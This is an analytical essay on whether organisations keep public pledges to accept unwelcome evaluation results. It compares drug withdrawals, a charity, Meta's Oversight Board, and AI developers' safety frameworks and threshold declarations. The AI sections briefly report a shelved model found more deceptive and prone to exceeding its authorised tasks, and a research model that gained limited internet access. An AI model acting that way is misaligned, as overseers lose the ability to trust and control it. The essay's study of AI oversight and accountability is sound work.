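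The two cases suggest that a public promise can achieve more than a legal power to withdraw a drug. The FDA had a clearer legal route to removing Makena than to removing Amylyx's drug, but Covis used the procedure to delay. However, the companies may have differed in many ways besides their promises, and Covis had an argument about a subgroup that Amylyx may not have had.

### How often do companies withdraw cancer drugs after a failed trial?

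Cancer drugs provide a larger comparison because companies have used accelerated approval most often for them. In *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021) looked for every approved use of a cancer drug for which the confirmatory trial had failed or had never been completed. They found 18 such uses, involving 10 drugs.

By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the 18 uses (61%). The FDA had revoked one more, the use of bevacizumab for breast cancer, over its maker's objection. The other six were still approved, including two that the FDA had upgraded to full approval. Excluding the two uses whose trials were never completed, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 9 of 16 (56%).

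The companies took a median of 1.6 years to withdraw a use after the announcement of a bad result, with a range of three months to almost four years. Amylyx acted faster than any of them, in about a month, even though it had more to lose than most. All but two of the cancer drugs that lost an approved use stayed on the market for other cancers, whereas Amylyx had nothing else to sell.

This is some of the better evidence that Klee's promise made a difference, but it is a single case, and a company willing to make such a promise may have been unusually willing to withdraw. Gyawali and colleagues also did not record whether any of the cancer companies had made promises. The fastest company in their study was the maker of olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma. Its trial was also a clear failure, as patients on the drug lived no longer and their cancer got worse sooner. Companies may act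 quickly mainly when they have no grounds to dispute a result.

Independent judgment also seems to matter. In April 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers to vote on six of the uses that had failed their trials. They voted to withdraw two and to keep four until another trial finished. That July the makers withdrew only those two, although one of the votes against them was just five to four. The companies may have been responding to the same evidence as the advisers, but they also knew that the FDA usually follows its advisers' recommendations.

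Doctors cut back on cancer drugs that had failed trials before the companies withdrew them. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* examined treatment records for 4,342 patients with five types of cancer. Drugs that the makers later withdrew accounted for 35.5% of new treatments before the negative trials came out, and 15.7% between then and the withdrawals. Demand fell by more than half, which fits Weston's prediction about ALS patients, but doctors were still starting some patients on drugs that had failed.

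### Newer figures and the 2022 reform

In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed all 167 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. About three-quarters of all cancer withdrawals had happened in the previous five years, so companies or the FDA seem to have become more willing to act. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years.

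These figures can't show how often companies comply after a failed trial, because many of the drugs passed their trials. Only 12 of the 31 withdrawals were explicitly for lack of benefit, and another nine were because there were no confirmatory data.

Companies can also avoid withdrawing a drug without openly defying a bad result, because "confirming benefit" is loosely defined. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* describes a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The abstract of that study, Liu and Kesselheim's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, covers 48 conversions from a wider set of approvals. The FDA based 40% of these conversions on evidence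 that patients lived longer, and 44% on evidence that they lived longer without their cancer getting worse, which does not always mean longer survival overall. It granted one conversion despite a negative trial.

A company can also take a long time to finish the trial. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their trial deadlines. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* concludes that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest, and advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign. Withdrawals have been rarer still outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found only one withdrawal for lack of evidence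 of efficacy among 57 approved uses, more than 11 years after approval.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which addresses some of these delays. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and requires companies to report on the trial's progress about every six months. It also lets the agency withdraw a drug without the kind of formal hearing Covis obtained, although the company still gets a written explanation, a meeting and a chance to appeal.

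Some evidence supports starting trials early. Among the cancer uses that were eventually withdrawn, Tibau and colleagues found that withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had already begun at approval, and 7.3 years if it had not. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how long ago the FDA approved them.

It is too soon to tell whether the reform has made withdrawals faster. The total number of withdrawn cancer uses was 31 in August 2024, and in the 2026 study it was also 31 a year later. This suggests that withdrawals haven't surged, but trials of many drugs approved under the new rules won't have finished yet. The reform also doesn't stop a company from arguing that an ambiguous trial succeeded.

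### A charity closes its own programme

Charities rarely face a regulator who can end a programme because it doesn't work. Evidence Action, a charity that expands anti-poverty programmes backed by promising research, promised to do this itself. Karen Levy, who worked there, told public radio reporters that the charity would keep testing its programmes as they grew. "If we find that they're not having impact," she said, "then we'll shut it down" (WJCT, 2019).

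One of the programmes, No Lean Season, lent money to poor farm workers in Bangladesh so they could travel to find work during the hungry months between planting and harvest. Earlier trials had found large benefits. At the end of 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named the programme one of its nine top charities.

In July 2018 Evidence Action began discussing with GiveWell the results of a new trial of No Lean Season, its programme of loans to help people migrate for work. The trial tested whether the loans led more people to migrate and increased their households' income or consumption. Apolitical reported that the results were disappointing. GiveWell announced in its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* that both organisations agreed the programme should no longer be a top charity, and that Evidence Action had stopped seeking more money for it.

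Evidence Action ran another trial in 2018 rather than closing the programme at that point. That was reasonable, because the programme had grown since the earlier trials, and the charity needed to know whether the idea itself had failed or only its partner's implementation of it.

Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019 without waiting for the second trial. Early that year it had ended its relationship with the local organisation that ran the programme, after allegations against that organisation. GiveWell reports that this was the deciding factor in the closure. Evidence Action thought it could make better use elsewhere of the resources needed to rebuild the programme, but did not conclude that the loans could never work.

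Evidence Action kept its promise, but it is hard to know how much the promise influenced its decision to close the programme. The charity might have continued the programme if the partnership had survived, particularly if the second trial had gone well. It also had other programmes to run and had already lost the recommendation that would have brought in donations. It has since wound down an education programme because of limited resources, so its closures don't always follow from evidence of failure.

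Levy's statement also doesn't prove that Evidence Action made the commitment before anyone knew the result, because the radio story appeared in January 2019, after the disappointing result but before the closure. The story did present the promise as a policy that the charity applied to all its programmes, and the charity's repeated trials fit that description.

The decision to stop fundraising is better evidence that the charity accepts unwelcome results, because it made that decision before it broke with its partner. It had also paid for another trial that could embarrass it, even though earlier trials had persuaded its donors.

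### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made a pledge to accept decisions, but they come from a panel rather than a trial. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, whose members include academics and former journalists, has reviewed appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual cases. The Board's recommendations for changing Meta's general rules are not binding, as Dawn explains.

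Meta seems to have kept its promise to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases. The Board's own five-year review found that the company had done so, according to Particle's news summary *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*.

Meta's record on the Oversight Board's recommendations is much more mixed. In its annual report for 2024, the Board said that 74% had led to "implementation or progress". Its more detailed count, as of August 2025, adds up to 315 recommendations.

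| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has shown that it implemented it fully | 60 | 19% |
| Meta has shown that it implemented part of it | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports implementing it but has not provided proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, including after a feasibility assessment | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

Meta describes its record more generously than the Board does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring whether a change is feasible doesn't oblige the company to make it. The Board's figure of 19% is more informative because the Board asks for proof.

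Some of the changes have been substantial. In 2024 Meta adopted a recommendation to label content made or altered with AI. After another recommendation, it gave users more specific notices when it removed posts at a government's request. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that the share of users notified about such restrictions rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. A company can have good reasons to turn down a recommendation, since the Board doesn't have to pay for the changes or make them work.

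A September 2026 case involved both kinds of decision. The Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The first video imitated the councillor's face and voice to show them making a remark about refugees that they never made. Meta had originally left that video up but agreed to remove it after the ruling (Infostart, 2026, *Hamis AI-videók*). The company had 60 days to respond to the recommendations, which included widening its rules on manipulated images.

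### Comparing the cases

| Case | Promise or duty | Judge | Cost of complying | Power to compel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amylyx | Do what is right for patients, including withdrawal, if PHOENIX fails | The company, using a trial with a fixed endpoint | Its only sales revenue | Conditional approval in Canada; a slower route in the US | Withdrew the drug in about a month |
| Makena | Legal duty to confirm the benefit | The FDA, after a hearing | All sales of the drug | Yes, but slow | Contested for years, then removed by order |
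| 18 uses of cancer drugs | Legal duty to confirm the benefit | The companies and the FDA | Usually one of several uses | Yes, but slow | 11 withdrawn, 1 revoked, 6 still approved |
| No Lean Season | Close programmes that have no impact | The charity, with GiveWell assessing the evidence | One programme among several | None, but GiveWell could stop recommending it | Stopped fundraising in 2018, closed in 2019 |
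| Meta: rulings | Carry out every ruling | The Oversight Board | Removing or restoring a post | Meta's own agreement to be bound | Followed, according to the Board |
| Meta: recommendations | Respond publicly | The Board, which asks for proof | Changing rules or systems used by billions of people | None | 60 of 315 fully implemented with proof |

Legal power doesn't explain these outcomes very well. Amylyx acted faster than companies that had a formal legal duty to act, and Meta follows rulings that are binding only because it agreed to be bound by them. But the FDA's legal power did matter for Makena, which Covis would probably have kept selling otherwise.

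The cost of complying explains more, as the earlier cost model would predict, but Amylyx is an exception. It gave up its whole ALS treatment business, at least for now, although the trial had probably already destroyed much of that business.

Meta provides the closest comparison because it receives both binding rulings and non-binding recommendations from the same Board. It follows the rulings but often delays or declines the recommendations. The rulings are also easy to follow, so the comparison can't show whether this or their being binding matters more. Meta also chose what it would be bound by. It gave the Board the final word on individual posts but kept control of the rules that apply to all the others.

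## What have AI developers done when evaluations went against them?

Like Meta, AI developers have mostly chosen for themselves what will bind them. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the first frontier safety framework, a developer's policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted one (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

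To write a framework, a developer starts with a way its models could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, and the safeguards a model would need once it reached that level. The developer evaluates new models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model has reached it, the developer must have the safeguards ready before releasing the model, and under the strictest frameworks must also stop training until the safeguards are ready.

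This is an acceptance pledge, but outsiders will find it much harder to check than Amylyx's. The PHOENIX trial produced one number that anyone could compare with a limit fixed in advance. A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world, and evaluations provide only indirect evidence of that. The developer also designs the evaluations, interprets them and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

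### A promise to pause, with a footnote

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. This could easily happen in an industry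 with several close rivals.

Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many people thought the promise to pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

The second version also changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. The company stopped specifying the tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough below the threshold. Under a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model if it had made that case or had put the stronger safeguards in place. This made the trigger vaguer, but it also meant that if Anthropic was too unsure to make the case, it needed the stronger safeguards before release.

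### Acting on an unclear result

Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model could do so. It therefore activated a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. These included programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, as well as better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

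Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company therefore cannot argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

This is the best example here of an AI developer keeping an acceptance pledge. Anthropic could have used the ambiguity as an excuse to do nothing. It also says it developed better classifiers because it needed them to comply with the policy. That is the company's own account, and it might have built them anyway, since a model that helps someone make a weapon would also be a disaster for Anthropic.

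Anthropic says the safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have done if keeping the pledge had meant giving up a model. It had also narrowed the requirements that same month, in a revision that took effect on 14 May. The ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The argument is plausible, but it would be more reassuring if the company had made it well before it needed to meet the standard.

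### Dropping the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment, but moved security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights to its recommendations for the industry.

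Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

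Anthropic also thought it might be impossible to meet some of the requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

These are reasonable arguments against an unconditional promise, but Anthropic's promise already had an exception for careless competitors. The company could have invoked the exception when the time came and explained why. Williams and Freund considered this option and rejected it, because Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the overall danger, even if it added a lot.

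They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer was seriously worried, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk and defends the release will attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had never thought a pause was very likely, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

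The change shows a weakness of voluntary pledges, whatever the merits of the new policy. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, rather than breaking it, before the promise could become much of a burden. An audit that compares a company's conduct only with its current policy would not reveal such a withdrawal.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic had another reason for the change. Under the old policy, if the company declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company thought this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had passed, which could mislead the public about the danger.

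To apply the earlier model of when pledgers keep their word, suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering that a developer has passed a threshold without admitting it, and the developer would lose 150 units if they did. Its average loss from keeping quiet is then 45 units. The developer therefore does better to admit passing the threshold if it would then lose 20 units by adding safeguards, but to keep quiet if it would lose 100 by pausing.

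This can happen without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, people who would lose a great deal by reaching one conclusion tend to ask for more evidence. The bank staff in McNamara's study similarly avoided acknowledging that a loan had deteriorated.

So a more severe consequence offers more protection when it is applied, but makes people less willing to admit that the trigger has been met. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequence, though it could have kept it and let someone else decide whether a model had passed the threshold. Version 3.0 provides for outside reviewers but requires them only in narrow circumstances, and they comment on the company's decisions rather than make them. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

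### A threshold that kept changing

The threshold for AI research is the best test of how the new policy works. Anthropic worries that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of the policy's two thresholds in this area. In the same note, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so depended on subjective judgments. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Version 3.0 then removed the lower threshold.

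The table shows how the definition changed.

| Date | What counts as reaching the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower threshold | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
| March 2025, higher threshold | AI dramatically speeds up progress | Protect the model's weights much more strongly |
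| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Pursue its published safety goals |
| April 2026 | As before, but "progress" means the abilities of models, not the productivity of researchers | As before |
| July 2026 | Progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further | As before, with outside review of its risk reports |

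The April change later became important, when staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told researchers that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with a weaker model, they had reported about half that gain. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, but if the threshold had meant doubling productivity, these answers would have put Anthropic far past it. Anthropic said that the threshold had always referred to the abilities of models, and that readers had pointed out the ambiguity.

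The July change dealt with a harder problem. Suppose progress in AI would have slowed to half its usual speed as the easy improvements ran out, but help from AI kept it at the usual speed. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect a process that feeds on itself, and that in this case progress might just continue at the same speed.

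Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the July definition, also gives an example of progress doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. Progress has doubled if they make two years' worth of improvement, or about 81-fold, in one year. The threshold is also met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

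Both changes are defensible, and Anthropic recorded them publicly. But the company was redefining the trigger while approaching it, much as a drug company might redefine a trial's endpoint while patients were being treated. The July version also reversed the default in cases of doubt. In 2025 Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, but now the AI research threshold counts as met only if the company determines that it has been.

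### The view from outside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, doubted Anthropic's judgment well before the threshold was met. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too imprecise to show much about the overall risk.

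In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

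The phrase "less than two" was accurate, but it made the company seem safely below its threshold, even though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement was mild, since most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

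The same day, METR published a broader assessment based on 11 weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI was responsible for most of it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

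Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. But in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

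If Anthropic published exactly how AI was speeding up its research, it might increase the risk it was reporting. This problem has no obvious parallel in the drug trials, because a company can publish the results of a failed trial without making its drug more dangerous.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

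Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the July definition includes acceleration that Anthropic expects. Waiting until faster progress shows up in test results would also be a mistake, because the research behind that progress would already have happened.

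The declaration seems to support Anthropic's argument that milder consequences would make it easier to declare a threshold. Anthropic declared one less than nine months after reducing the consequences. The old incentives would not have encouraged a company to announce an adverse result about itself on the basis of a forecast.

But there are other explanations. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so Anthropic would have looked evasive if it had kept saying the threshold was some way off. Anthropic also had a strong reason to be careful because companies can face legal action over misleading statements in a prospectus. The August report also counts against the incentive argument, because its public version sounded more confident than the private one even though the milder consequences already applied.

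Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Announcing such a result mainly to investors is a strange way to keep a public pledge, especially one meant partly to alert governments to the danger.

### What did the policy require?

Anthropic did not have to stop anything just because it had met the threshold. Under version 3.4, it must do the following:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from theft
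- keep central records of all its critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or by AI systems
- examine Claude systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic had already done some of these things. It launched the security research by April 2026. On 6 October it completed the goal of outperforming the outsiders, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic deserves credit for completing goals early, but this also means that meeting the threshold required less new action than the list suggests.

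Under the 2025 version, the equivalent threshold would have called for security that could resist theft by most governments, or a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide it. It is unclear how demanding this would have been in practice, because the company had never fully defined those safeguards and could have used its escape clause.

Anthropic's current policy includes two promises to delay. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised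 to.

### A delay that nobody had required

Anthropic did slow down that autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

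These steps probably hurt the company commercially, since its rivals were only a few months behind or ahead, but the threshold did not require them. Amodei said they were voluntary and that no security incident had caused the delay. The timing supports him. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that when Anthropic declared the threshold met, its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

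Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay was real, since nobody else had seen the original schedule. It concludes that something probably was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and another new model on 9 November.

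Amodei also announced a new pledge. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The pledge is better written than much of the main policy because it has a clear trigger and a fixed period. But it exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research.

Fourteen days is also very short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei himself recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The statistician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that Claude would reach a critical level of ability after six more generations. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days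 in total.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Though it sounds stronger than anything in the current policy, this statement resembles Watts's promise to accept any result. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and the company itself would judge that evidence.

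### OpenAI's cancelled model

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded even more visibly in 2026 by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

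OpenAI's response to this adverse result was costly, but it is hard to connect to a public pledge. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but did not specify how much deception would stop a release. Jain's mention of company standards suggests that OpenAI had some internal limit, but outsiders who haven't seen it can't tell whether the company followed an existing rule or decided at the time.

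OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an AI agent work on their files and accounts don't want one that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost a month or two of sales of a new model, whereas Amylyx lost its only product.

OpenAI interrupted its training twice that year. Axios reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

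The September pause was a response to an incident rather than a disappointing score, and the 2025 framework did not list such an incident as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since written stricter rules. These require an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, with a review before the model moves from research to staff use and another before release. If OpenAI shelves another model under these rules, it will be easier to say whether it kept a promise.

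No public pledge clearly required the most expensive steps that developers took in 2026. Earlier pledges may still have helped indirectly, since a company that has spent three years preparing for thresholds will have staff and tests that can detect a problem. But Anthropic delayed a model after giving up its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can slow down without a binding promise. It isn't clear that either company would have accepted a delay of a year.

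### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reduces the pressure on its critical thresholds by setting alert thresholds that models reach first. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack ability but not the critical one. This meant that a later version might reach the critical level within months. The company said it was speeding up its work on safeguards in response.

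An early warning only requires a company to prepare, so the company has much less reason to hide it. The warning also leaves a public record, which makes it harder for the company to act surprised when a later model reaches the real threshold. Anthropic has considered something similar for AI research, noting in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

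An alert doesn't test whether the company will accept a serious loss. Google DeepMind's response is closer to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards than to OpenAI's decision to shelve a model.

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international AI safety commitment it had signed in 2024, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether the commitment should apply to a release labelled experimental, a question that a more precise pledge would have settled.

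### Who counts the kept commitments?

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy after the policy's first year in force. It found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from its models, and changed one test without updating the policy. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. In response to the late evaluations, it extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six.

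Few companies would have volunteered, as Anthropic did, that a deadline had slipped by three days, and the longer interval may well have led to better tests. But when a company sets a rule, reports its own breach and then relaxes the rule, its record of compliance will tend to improve whatever it does. Under the current policy, an outside party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

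*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is an independent assessment of promises that 16 companies made to the American government from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. It graded each company on its public disclosures, using a detailed scoring system based on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

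Most of these commitments were promises to do something regardless of what evaluations showed, so the scores are weak evidence of how companies treat unwelcome results. The scores also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may have had excellent security but kept it private to avoid helping thieves, and they would have received the same score as companies that had done nothing.

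## How could a pledge about AI risk evaluations be written and tested?

Outsiders learn little from a developer's record of keeping its commitments if the developer wrote them loosely or can change them at any time. For outsiders to be able to check a pledge, the developer would have to settle six things before anyone tested the model: what result triggers the pledge, who judges whether that result has occurred, how the developer will respond, which models and uses the pledge covers, how the developer can amend it, and what the consequences of a breach are.

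### Six choices and their drawbacks

The strongest trigger for a pledge is a score on a named set of tasks, with a rule for handling uncertainty. The company then can't redefine the threshold as a model approaches it. But a fixed set of tasks may miss dangers that appear later, which is one reason Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. A company could keep the fixed test and also let new evidence activate the pledge, but not cancel it once a model has reached the threshold.

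The judge should be outside the company and should make the decision, not just comment on it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. An outside judge has less of a conflict of interest but may understand the model less well than its developers. There are also few candidates. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help to create them.

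The best response to pledge is a specific action that starts as soon as the trigger is met. A pledge of "appropriate safeguards" leaves the decision for later, as Amylyx's pledge to do "what is right for patients" did. The drawback of naming an action in advance is that a different one may turn out to be safer. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws, giving it quickly to the people who can fix them might protect the public more than withholding it.

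A pledge should cover use inside the company as well as public release, because a model can help build its successor, or an employee can steal it, before release. Anthropic's risk reports must cover an unreleased model only if the company has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. A pledge covering all internal use would be stricter, but staff need to use a model to make it safe, so the pledge would have to exempt safety work and someone would have to decide what counts as safety work. The pledge should also name successor models, since Lilley and Wheaton's respondents mostly stuck to their advance answers only on the exact question they had been asked.

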